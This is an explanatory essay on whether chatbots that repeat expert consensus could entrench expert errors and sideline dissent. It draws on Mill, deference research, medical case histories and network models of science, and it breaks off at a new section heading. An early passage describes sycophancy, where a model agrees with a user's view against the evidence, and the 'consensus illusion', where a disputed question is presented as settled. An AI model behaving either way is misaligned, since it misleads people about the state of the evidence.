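# Can AI systems that repeat expert consensus entrench expert errors and suppress dissent?

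## What is the worry about AI systems that repeat expert consensus?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Hundreds of millions of people now ask them questions that they used to take to a search engine, a textbook or a doctor. Some of those questions are contested, meaning that qualified people disagree about the answer. AI systems often answer them with the position of the recognised experts, or of an official body such as a health agency. A policy of answering this way is called consensus-anchored answering.

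Critics fear that AI systems that repeat expert consensus to everybody at once will make expert errors last longer. Repeating the consensus is a good rule of thumb, because most people can't check a claim about vaccines or monetary policy for themselves, and the view that most specialists share is usually a better guess than their own. But specialists are sometimes wrong together, and such an error may be corrected only because a dissenter keeps arguing and other people can hear. A dissenter here means someone qualified to judge the question who rejects the consensus on it, rightly or wrongly. Whether the critics are right depends on several separate claims, most of which researchers can test.

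### How an answer gets its content

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can push its answers towards the expert view or away from it. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) stresses that this process doesn't check whether a sentence is true. Pretraining therefore favours whatever people have written often. That may be the expert view, but repetitions of a popular myth can easily outnumber the journal articles that refute it. The paper also lists a failure called the "consensus illusion", in which an answer presents one narrow perspective on a disputed question and leaves the reader thinking that everyone agrees.

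The next stage is post-training, in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In this way the model picks up the raters' opinions and their preference for agreeable answers. This can result in sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user even against the evidence. Sycophancy sometimes works against the consensus, because the model may repeat and praise a heterodox view that the user states.

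Developers also train models on written rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes at length how the company wants its model Claude to behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic training material and to rank responses. OpenAI has a comparable public document, the Model Spec. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that OpenAI had reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

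A system that uses retrieval also looks up documents when it receives a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. If the search ranks official pages first, the answer will probably favor the official view, even where the pretraining text was evenly split.

The difference between these routes matters to anyone who wants a different outcome, because a company can rewrite a rule or a search setting between releases but has far less control over what people have already published.

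### Consensus and institutional position

"The experts say" can refer to expert consensus, which is broad agreement among the people who study a question, or to an institutional position, which is what an official or professional body states about it. The two often coincide, but the institution may lag behind, lead or contradict the people who do the research. For example, if a medical association revises its guidelines every six years, most specialists may have changed their minds by year five. An AI system that quotes the guideline would then be repeating a view that the field no longer holds.

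A mistake that most specialists would catch is comparatively easy to fix, because they already know the better answer. When the consensus itself is wrong, hardly anyone can tell at the time. An AI system that gives the same answers as most specialists can still fail completely in that case.

In its rules for Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude's confidence in a claim to follow the evidence, even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason to. This is harder, because the model then has to judge the evidence better than the field does. Somebody must also decide which bodies count as authorities. Owain Evans and colleagues discussed the dangers of this power in 2021, when they proposed truthfulness standards for AI.

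### The argument in five steps

The critics' case becomes testable once its parts are apart. Each step below comes with the sort of finding that would refute it.

1. On contested questions, models give the consensus or institutional position. To refute this, researchers would put live disputes to the main systems and find that the answers lay out the dispute, or follow the better evidence where it runs against the official view.
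2. A few models that err alike serve very many people. Mistakes that several sources make together are correlated errors, and a population that relies on one model, or on models that behave alike, is a monoculture. The step fails if models from different companies get different questions wrong, so that a user who asked two of them would notice.
3. Users adopt the answers, and dissenters lose their hearing. Experiments could sink the claim about users by showing that people keep their own view, or read the answer and then check the sources. The claim about dissenters would fall if their work found as many readers, citations and grants as it did before chatbots.
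4. AI-written text returns to the sources that models and experts learn from. Some of it certainly does: Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that authors ran at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 through a language model. The step would still fail if this text left the range of views in the sources unchanged, for instance because writers use the models only to polish their English.
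5. Mistaken views therefore last longer. The finding to look for here is that fields with heavy AI use drop refuted claims as quickly as comparable fields without it, or more quickly.

The first three steps alone would be enough to delay a correction. The return of AI-written text could make the delay much longer, and if the lock-in hypothesis is right, contrary evidence could stop shifting the dominant belief. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that the loop can run without anyone retraining a model, since people and institutions also pick up machine-written phrasing and pass it on.

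There is a gap between the third step and the fifth, because it is mostly scientists who correct scientific errors. If millions of laypeople adopt a chatbot's answer while researchers keep arguing as before, the consensus can still change as quickly as it would have otherwise. So evidence about researchers, peer reviewers and funders should count for more than evidence about the general public.

The fifth step is the hardest to test because nobody knows which current consensus views will turn out to be wrong. Scientific errors can also last for decades, and chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022.

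There is already some experimental evidence on the first step. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports tests in which models answered questions in mathematics, law and medicine alongside a note that somebody endorsed a particular answer. The endorser could be a high school student or a professor, a first-year law student or a senior legal counsel, or a medical student or a board-certified physician. The more expert the endorser, the more a correct endorsement raised accuracy and the more a wrong one misled the models. When a high-ranking endorser was wrong, the models also became more confident in the error. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were about as susceptible as the rest.

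So models respond to rank itself. This doesn't show that they repeat the consensus on contested questions, because the test questions had known answers and the endorsement came from one person described in the prompt. A model might defer to a professor in the prompt and still describe an ongoing scientific dispute fairly. Anthropic's written policy is some evidence against the claim that models repeat the consensus, but it is a statement of intent, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

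### Mill on silencing an opinion

The worry is much older than computers. Its classic statement is in the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which defends free discussion on four grounds. A silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth that the prevailing view leaves out. Even if the prevailing view is wholly true, people who never hear it contested come to hold it as a prejudice, and in time they forget what it means.

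Expert error is a case in which the silenced opinion may be true. Mill argued that anyone who silences a discussion assumes infallibility, by which he meant "the undertaking to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the other side. He did not object to feeling certain. People may reasonably act on a belief when everyone has had the chance to refute it and no one has succeeded. If they take away that chance, they lose their grounds for confidence, even if the belief is true.

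A chatbot that gives the consensus does not obviously silence anyone, since dissenters can still publish and users can still ask for the other side. The critics therefore need a further premise, that leaving a view out of the answer most people read has much the same effect as suppressing it. Mill offers them some support, because he thought social pressure in the England of his day did more than the law to keep unpopular opinions quiet. It killed no one and rooted out no opinions, but it led people to disguise what they thought, and heresies survived in small circles without ever reaching general debate. However, stigma punishes the speaker, and leaving a view out of an answer may not. Only evidence about readers and about dissenters' careers can show whether the analogy holds.

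Another of Mill's observations applies more directly to AI systems. He wrote that people who distrust their own judgement rely on "the world", by which each of them means his own party, sect, church or class. The same causes that made a man a Churchman in London, he noted, would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. Relying on one's own group is a poor way to find the truth, but because groups differ, people end up holding rival opinions. If people everywhere relied on the same few AI models instead, their opinions would vary less.

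Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as mankind improved, and he thought this narrowing of opinion was beneficial when the opinion was true and equally dangerous when it was false. So a finding that AI makes people converge on expert views would not by itself show harm. We would also need to know how often those views are wrong and whether anyone could still correct them. Mill also considered having ordinary people trust specialists to deal with objections for them, but he replied that even then, specialists cannot answer objections that nobody states.

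### Why deference can be right for each person and bad for the group

People defer to a source when they adopt its view because the source holds it, without judging the evidence themselves. This can help every individual and still hurt the group, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose eleven people face a yes-or-no question. Each of them, working alone, gets such questions right 70 per cent of the time, and an AI system gets them right 80 per cent of the time, so each person has a good reason to adopt the AI's answer. But if the eleven judge independently and then vote, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel. If they all copy the AI, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Copying the AI therefore makes the group less accurate even though it makes each person more accurate. The group does best if the eleven judge for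 themselves first and then count the AI's answer as two extra votes. The majority is then right about 94 per cent of the time, provided the AI's mistakes are independent of theirs.

This result depends on people making mistakes independently. Real people read the same newspapers and study under the same teachers, and if their mistakes already coincide, there is little independence for the AI to reduce. The result also depends on the AI being only somewhat more accurate than the individuals. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, the eleven would do better to copy it than to vote without it. But a system that merely repeats the consensus can't be more accurate than the consensus, however capable the underlying model is.

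Voting captures only part of how science works, because scientists who disagree also try different approaches. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite work by the philosophers Philip Kitcher, Helen Longino and Kevin Zollman on why research communities need this variety. Pursuing rival approaches divides the labour, critics with other perspectives catch errors, and a temporary diversity of opinion keeps the community from settling on an answer too early. A researcher who pursues an unlikely hypothesis may therefore benefit the field even if it is a poor bet for the researcher.

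Lange examines the individual's side of the problem in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). Lange defines AI preemptionism as the view that once a user recognises an AI system as an authority in some domain, its output should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The argument for this view is that if a source has a reliably better track record than a person, mixing in that person's own judgement risks making the result worse. Lange rejects the view because of three objections that philosophers had already raised about deference to human authorities, and which Lange thinks apply more strongly to AI.

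One worry is uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, but users who see an impressive record and can't see the reasoning may assume that the system has already taken their own reasons into account. Another worry is entrenchment. A person who grew up trusting a corrupt community's authorities, and who always defers to them, has no way to escape their errors. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can shape what users see and because it shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that can warn people a human expert may be wrong. Current chatbots can and do express doubt, and Anthropic explicitly asks for it, so that last claim is too strong for them. But Li and colleagues argue that a model's confident tone often hides how uncertain it is, so the doubt may not appear where a user needs it. The remaining objection is that people who defer completely give up their own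 grounds for a belief and may get none in return. For example, a doctor who accepts an opaque diagnosis and stops reasoning about the case won't understand the diagnosis.

Lange proposes instead that the output should count as one piece of evidence among others, a "total evidence" view. In practice it comes to deference by default, with four conditions under which the user should hold back:

- the question lies outside the domain in which anyone has validated the system;
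- there are signs of systematic bias or recurring error;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange also concludes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. Some narrow medical-imaging tools come closest. By that standard, people shouldn't yet defer by default to a general chatbot's answer on a contested question.

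Weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgement is sensible for one person, but it does less for the group. Each of the eleven people now has a judgement that is right 70 per cent of the time and an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who weighs these correctly will side with the adviser every time, so the group is again right 80 per cent of the time. Weighing helps the group only when people's reasons differ in strength, so that those with strong grounds for doubt act on them, or when people record their own judgement before they consult the AI.

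The condition about a disagreeing authority also has a weakness. It can prompt users to hold back only if they learn that such an authority exists, and an answer based on expert consensus may not mention one. Consulting a second AI system won't expose an error if both systems make the same mistakes. Independent evidence is a more reliable reason to hold back, at least for specialists, because a researcher with unpublished data knows that the system can't have taken it into account.

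## How do experts go wrong, and what part do dissenters play in putting it right?

To judge whether AI slows the correction of errors that experts share, we need to know how long such errors lasted before AI, who challenged them, and what finally changed people's minds. Most of the well-documented cases come from medicine, probably because a wrong medical theory leads to a treatment that can eventually be tested on patients.

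### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid and stress, but the main cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Pathologists had been describing small curved bacteria in the stomach lining since about 1870 but dismissed them as contaminants, according to *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*.

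The dissenters were Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Western Australia, and Barry Marshall, a doctor still in training. *Managing dangerous liaisons* describes how Warren noticed the bacteria in biopsies going back to 1979 and saw that they occurred with inflammation. He and Marshall identified the organism in 1982 and published their findings in *The Lancet* in 1983 and 1984. Most specialists believed that no germ could survive in stomach acid, so Marshall and another researcher, Morris, swallowed the bacteria themselves (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013, *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*). Both developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and researchers could recover the bacteria from the lining.

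The self-experiments dealt with the objection about acid, but they produced gastritis, not ulcers. The decisive evidence came from trials in which ulcers usually came back in patients who took only acid-lowering drugs, but mostly didn't after antibiotics had cleared the infection. In 1994 a consensus conference at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacteria. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

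The official change came ten years after the main paper, which is not obviously slow, given that the trials took time. The long neglect before 1979 is stranger. The usual explanation is that a single study from 1954 closed the subject for decades. In it, Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria.

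Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this explanation by searching English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers analysed, 145 contained the string "acid". Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed them among other factors. So the field had already dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers by the time Palmer looked. The search left out other languages, and automatic tagging may have hidden a few relevant papers, but neither is likely to explain such a wide gap.

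Researchers had mostly respectable reasons for dropping the bacterial theory of ulcers. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others failed to replicate their results. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, thought ulcers began with infections in and around the mouth, and he advised surgeons to cut out the infected sites, which turned out to be dangerous and impractical. Surgeons had also learned to treat ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion. This seemed to work fairly well, so doctors had little reason to look for another theory. Freedberg and Barron did find spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, and they pointed out the problem with the staining method that Palmer later used. Palmer even cited them, but Radomski and colleagues note that hardly anyone took the work further.

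Almost no one was working on the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, and for patients this neglect had the same effect as suppression would have had.

### Peanuts and infants

In 1998 the UK Department of Health advised that infants with a family history of allergic disease should avoid peanuts until the age of three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice around the same time. *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* explains that officials were worried about a rise in peanut allergy. Avoidance was a plausible precaution, but no trial had shown that it worked.

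The challenge came from other allergy researchers. In the mid-2000s a British group noticed that peanut allergy was far more common among Jewish children in the UK than in Israel. The difference was about tenfold, according to *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*, although the two populations have similar genetic backgrounds. The researchers followed up a difference in diet, described in *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity*. British parents typically kept peanut products away from their children, while Israeli parents often gave theirs Bamba, a puffed corn snack with peanut butter, as one of their first solid foods.

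A comparison between two countries can't settle such a question, since the children's lives differ in many other ways. So the researchers ran a randomised trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP), and published the result in 2015. They enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They excluded another 76 whose skin tests suggested they were probably already allergic. They asked half the families to avoid peanut until the child turned five, and the other half to feed the child at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week.

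At age five, 17.2 per cent of the children in the group that avoided peanut had a peanut allergy, compared with 3.2 per cent in the group that ate it. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* reports that this amounts to one allergy prevented for every 7.1 infants who ate peanut. *Prevention of Food Allergy* reports that the effect held both for infants with no skin reaction at the start (13.7 compared with 1.9 per cent) and for those with a slight one (35.3 compared with 10.6 per cent). In a follow-up study, children who had eaten peanut for years remained protected after twelve months without it.

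The official advice had therefore been the opposite of what infants like these needed. It lasted about a decade in its original form. The UK withdrew it in 2009 for lack of evidence, and according to *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States*, an American expert panel found in 2010 that there was not enough evidence for delaying such foods. Advice to introduce peanut early came only after LEAP, and it reached the US national guidelines in 2017.

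The old advice probably did harm, though nobody can say exactly how much. Peanut allergy among American children rose from 0.4 per cent in 1999 to about 2 per cent by 2010, but rates were already rising before officials issued any advice, and LEAP measured the effect of avoiding peanuts only in high-risk infants.

The peanut researchers worked inside the profession and raised the money for a large trial. In this case, it took a long time for someone to ask the question, but the institutions changed their position soon after seeing the result.

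### COVID-19 and the air

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) said on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Its experts thought the virus spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and large droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. So health agencies told people to keep their distance and wash their hands, and paid much less attention to ventilation.

Many of the scientists who objected studied aerosols, particles small enough to float in the air for minutes or hours. They could point to outbreaks that droplets alone did not easily explain. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020, for example, one singer had symptoms, and 52 of the other 60 people then fell ill. In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal to the health authorities with the support of 239 scientists. Within days the WHO conceded that it could not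 rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. On 30 April 2021 it changed its public guidance to say that people could catch the virus from aerosols that linger in such rooms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made a similar change a week later.

Evidence from outbreaks, air samples and laboratory work, rather than any single experiment, built up until the droplet account could no longer explain it. The correction took about thirteen months, which was very fast compared with the ulcer case but slow for a pandemic. More than three million people died of COVID-19 in that time, though there is no good way to tell how many of them better advice on ventilation and masks would have saved.

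Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, traced the mistake partly to Charles Chapin, an American public health official who argued in 1910 that diseases rarely spread through the air. He was fighting the old belief that bad air causes illness, and much of his argument was right. His view became standard teaching, and later doctors needed unusually strong evidence before they would call a disease airborne.

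The case also shows why it matters to distinguish expert consensus from an institution's position. Infection-control doctors and aerosol physicists were each experts on part of the question, but they disagreed, and the WHO's position reflected the doctors' view. The 23 authors in Jimenez's group include chemists, engineers, doctors and historians, and no official body represents that mix of fields. The WHO's position also had effects well beyond the clinic, because platforms such as YouTube used it in their rules on pandemic claims.

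### HIV and South Africa

The dissenters in these three cases are famous because they were right, but Peter Duesberg was wrong. Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had a strong record on retroviruses, the family of viruses that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and that drug use and other factors caused AIDS. By the late 1990s the evidence against him was overwhelming, above all because combinations of antiretroviral drugs, which attack the virus, had sharply reduced deaths wherever patients could get them.

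His view then gained a powerful supporter in Thabo Mbeki of South Africa. Around 2000, a fifth of pregnant women there carried HIV, and AIDS was the leading cause of death. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* reports that Mbeki, soon to be president, came across a newspaper article by a magistrate without medical training who drew on American denialist writing. Mbeki attacked AIDS researchers and delayed the introduction of antiretrovirals. He and his health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and whether the drugs were safe. Duesberg and another denialist, David Rasnick, sat on the president's advisory panel.

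Researchers later compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports their estimate that the shortfall led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives, or about 2.2 million years of life. The government also didn't run a feasible programme to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and 35,000 babies were born with the virus as a result.

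Estimates of this kind depend on what one thinks was feasible. *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, a later modelling study, estimates that treatment prevented 1.72 million adult deaths from 2000 to 2014, and would have prevented 2.20 million if South Africa had moved swiftly to follow WHO guidelines and most diagnosed people had taken the drugs. The difference of about 480,000 deaths is partly due to delays unrelated to Mbeki's beliefs, so it doesn't confirm the earlier figure, but it does make the order of magnitude believable.

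An outsider could have told Marshall from Duesberg by what happened when other people tested their claims. Antibiotics cured ulcers, as Marshall's theory predicted, but antiretrovirals kept AIDS patients alive, which made no sense if HIV was harmless, as Duesberg claimed. Credentials would not have distinguished the two men. The commentary *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* stresses that none of the leading denialists had ever worked with HIV or AIDS, but Duesberg had better credentials in virology than Marshall had in gastroenterology. Their complaints would not have helped either, since both men called the establishment closed-minded.

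South Africa's losses came from its government acting on a dissenting view that had already failed its tests. Duesberg's papers alone would have done much less damage. The case therefore gives little reason to keep dissent out of scientific journals, though it is a very good argument against giving every dissenter the same weight in medical advice.

### How often are the experts wrong?

Famous cases can't tell us how often consensus fails, because people remember them for being unusual. Two kinds of systematic study come closer.

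The first counts medical practices that failed when tested properly. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, examined 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They looked for "medical reversals", established practices that a trial shows to be no better than an earlier or simpler alternative. They found 415 candidates and removed 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, leaving 396, or 13 per cent of the trials.

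One of these reversals concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 per cent of those who didn't. The stockings also caused more adverse events, 5 per cent against 1 per cent.

The 13 per cent is a share of all the trials, including 1,373 that tested new treatments, which by definition can't count as reversals. Reversals make up 24 per cent of the trials that tested established practices, but systematic reviews had confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals, and counting just those lowers the share to 13 per cent. A similar study of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, which is 4 per cent of all the trials or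 13 per cent of those that tested established practices.

The range of an eighth to a quarter is not a reliable estimate of how often expert consensus in medicine fails, because some factors push it up and others push it down. Researchers are more likely to run a trial when they already suspect a problem, and a leading journal may prefer a surprising result, both of which raise the figure. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as "established" if guidelines endorsed it or doctors demonstrably used it outside a trial. Their list even includes wearable fitness trackers for long-term weight loss, which doubtfully ever had expert consensus behind them. But many practices have never been tested in a trial, and some of those must be useless too, so leaving them out lowers the figure. A failure rate for treatments is also a poor guide to the reliability of other kinds of claims, such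 as whether smoking causes cancer or how old the Earth is, where the evidence comes from many independent methods.

The study does establish that widely used practices fail often enough to make testing them very valuable. Public or other non-industry funders alone paid for 64 per cent of the trials that led to reversals, and industry alone paid for 9 per cent. Few companies want to finance a trial that might end sales of their own product. Most of this correction is routine work by people who wouldn't be considered dissenters.

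The second kind of study examines whether eminent scientists keep rival ideas out. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win because their opponents die. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published far less in the field. Other researchers published about 8 per cent more, and the additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from researchers who had not worked in the field before.

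The study's design is strong because the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of the science. The result suggests that some people with good ideas had stayed away while the star was alive. Still, 8 per cent is a modest increase, and a highly cited newcomer isn't necessarily correcting an error. The star may have been right, and others may have stayed away because the star was already working on the interesting problems. The study is therefore evidence that a star's presence discourages others from entering a field, but only indirect evidence that it prolongs mistakes.

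Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* gives a more direct example from research on Alzheimer's disease, where the theory that a protein called amyloid beta causes the illness dominated for decades. Scientists who questioned it told interviewers that journals had rejected their papers and that opponents had blocked their grants and cancelled their talks. Their accounts are useful, but every field also rejects many bad papers whose authors feel wronged. The amyloid theory also remains viable. Drugs that remove amyloid from the brain slow the disease slightly, so nobody can yet count this case as a corrected error.

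### Why a field gains from people who back the weaker idea

In the ulcer case, each researcher had fair reasons to drop the bacterial hypothesis, but the field would have done better if a few had kept working on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how reasonable choices by individual researchers can lead to a worse result for their field.

Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays and work out the structure from the pictures, or they can guess at the structure and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays. Each chemist, being rational, therefore chooses X-rays, and in Kitcher's story they still have not solved the problem.

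The trouble is that extra people help less and less. The fiftieth chemist with an X-ray machine adds very little, while the first one to build models might find what the others can't. Kitcher puts this in a formula. Suppose that with *n* people on a method, its chance of success is

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here *p* is the best chance the method could ever offer, however many people worked on it, and *k* measures how quickly additional people bring it closer to that ceiling. If the community has *N* researchers and wants the best overall chance of an answer, the number who should use the better method is

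n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings for the better and the worse method.

For example, with 100 chemists, ceilings of 60 per cent for X-rays and 30 per cent for models, and k = 0.05, the formula assigns 57 people to X-rays and 43 to models. This gives the community about an 83 per cent chance of success, compared with just under 60 per cent if everyone uses X-rays. So more than two-fifths of the community should use a method that is only half as promising. With only ten chemists, all of them should use X-rays, because each adds more to the chance of success that way than by using models.

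The calculation relies on assumptions that don't always hold. Kitcher supposes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed, and also that everyone will recognise a correct answer. The second assumption is roughly true for a molecule's structure, but much less true for a dispute over monetary policy, where the minority might be right for years without being able to show it. He also considers a second formula in which a method gives poor returns until a critical mass of people use it, so a lone dissenter contributes almost nothing. If reaching a method's full potential would take the entire community or more, everyone should join the better one.

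Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it (doing research to develop it). A scientist can think an idea is probably false and still work on it because too few others do. His examples include Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents. Du Toit was perhaps being unreasonable, but geology benefited from his work. Another example is Joseph Priestley, who long defended phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things release. His defence failed, but Kitcher thinks it was useful too, because it gave the old theory every chance to succeed.

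The same distinction between pursuing a theory and believing it applies to HIV. When a few laboratories pursue an unlikely theory, the main cost is their salaries, but people die when a government withholds treatment because it believes the theory.

### How sharing results can lose the better idea

Kitcher's chemists need someone to keep working on the less popular method. Kevin Zollman showed how a community can lose such people simply because its members keep each other well informed.

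Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* starts with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who can use an old treatment that everyone understands or a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent respectively. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one.

Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both get discouraging results by chance. Each such result has a probability of 40 per cent if the new treatment is better and 60 per cent if it is worse. The four share their results and update their estimates to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent. All of these are below 50, so all four use the old treatment. That teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong. This happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), even though nobody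 has made a mistake in reasoning.

If D had not heard about C's result, D would have ended at about 56 per cent and carried on. Another round of data might then have put everyone right.

Zollman tested whether this holds more generally by simulating groups of three to ten researchers, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better.
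2. Those above 50 per cent use the new method for a round, and the rest use the old one.
3. They all look at their own results and at those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
4. The rounds continue until everyone has returned to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

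Zollman varied who sees whose results. In a cycle, the researchers sit in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results. A wheel adds links from everyone to one member of the ring. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results. Over 10,000 runs for each setting, the cycle settled on the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network settled fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle. In the complete network, an unlucky run of results reaches everyone at once, and researchers who might have continued with the new method give up together. In the cycle, an unlucky run reaches only two neighbours, but good results also stay local.

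The wheel is relevant to AI because a chatbot that everyone consults resembles the person at its centre. Bala and Goyal had studied a similar arrangement in infinitely large groups and called the people whom everybody watches a "royal family". Adding a royal family could lead a community to settle on a wrong answer that it could not otherwise have settled on. In Zollman's smaller groups, however, having someone at the centre did less harm than having everybody watch everybody, and the number of connections was the best predictor of failure.

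### How far the model reaches

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found the effect is fragile. Zollman had assumed that the old method works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, a difference so small that misleading results are common. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, raising the new method to 51 per cent shrank the cycle's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5 per cent eliminated the advantage.

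Larger groups also did well without any restriction on what their members saw. At Zollman's original setting, 100 researchers in a complete network found the better method 99.12 per cent of the time, in 20 rounds on average. In a cycle they always found it but took 1,977 rounds, a delay hardly anyone would accept for less than one percentage point. The advantage of seeing less grew when researchers collected less data in each round. So it appears only when the question is hard because few people work on it, samples are small and the rival methods perform almost equally well. The advantage never reversed, but over most of the range it was too small to detect.

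Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that we should be less confident that well-connected real communities go wrong in this way. They also think it odd to respond to scarce data by hiding some of it. Researchers can protect a field just as well by being stubborn, by occasionally trying the less promising option, or by requiring more evidence before they reject a theory, and everyone still sees all the data.

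The model has little historical support. Zollman illustrated it with the ulcer story, treating Palmer's study as the misleading result that reached everyone. That illustration fails if Radomski and colleagues are right that the field had already given up on bacteria. They doubt that a good replacement exists. It would have to be a case where scientists abandoned the better theory mainly because misleading results had spread widely. They point out that when a result spreads widely, more people also get the chance to spot what is wrong with it.

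In their reply, Rosenstock and colleagues accept one part of Zollman's argument, that a community facing a hard problem needs some variety of approach for a while, however that variety is maintained. They find this in all the models they discuss. In a more recent survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety matters little for easy problems. He also reviews experiments in which groups searched for good solutions to a puzzle. Groups sometimes did better when their members could see less of each other's attempts.

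How much this matters for real disputes depends on how many of them are hard in the relevant sense, which nobody has measured. But scientists tend to settle easy questions quickly, so the questions that stay contested are probably harder than average, and those are the ones where anchoring answers to the consensus makes a difference.

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that keep a variety of theories alive can also do harm by stopping a field from agreeing quickly on one that works. In South Africa around 2000, for example, lingering dissent over whether HIV causes AIDS helped delay treatment. But researchers left to themselves will probably explore too little, since an unlikely idea is often a bad risk for the person who pursues it.

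In all these simulations the researchers share their data with each other. Experts often share only their conclusions, and a group can then go wrong even more easily. Zollman illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out or outweighs your own draw. The second may have drawn the same as you and followed the first, and the third would have said "red" regardless. You say "red" too, and so does everyone after you. The group appears to agree overwhelmingly, but its agreement may rest on little more than the first person's three marbles.

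Economists call this an information cascade. An AI system that reports only a field's verdict leaves out the evidence behind it, so users can't tell a consensus that rests on many separate studies from one that rests on a few early ones. When experimenters ran the marble game with people and paid them for correct answers, groups wasted much of the information they held. But some players ignored the crowd and announced what their own marbles suggested, which helped later players by giving them new information.

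## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Checking a chatbot's answer with another company's chatbot helps only if the two get different questions wrong. If they make the same mistakes, the user may become more confident in a wrong answer.

### What a second opinion is worth

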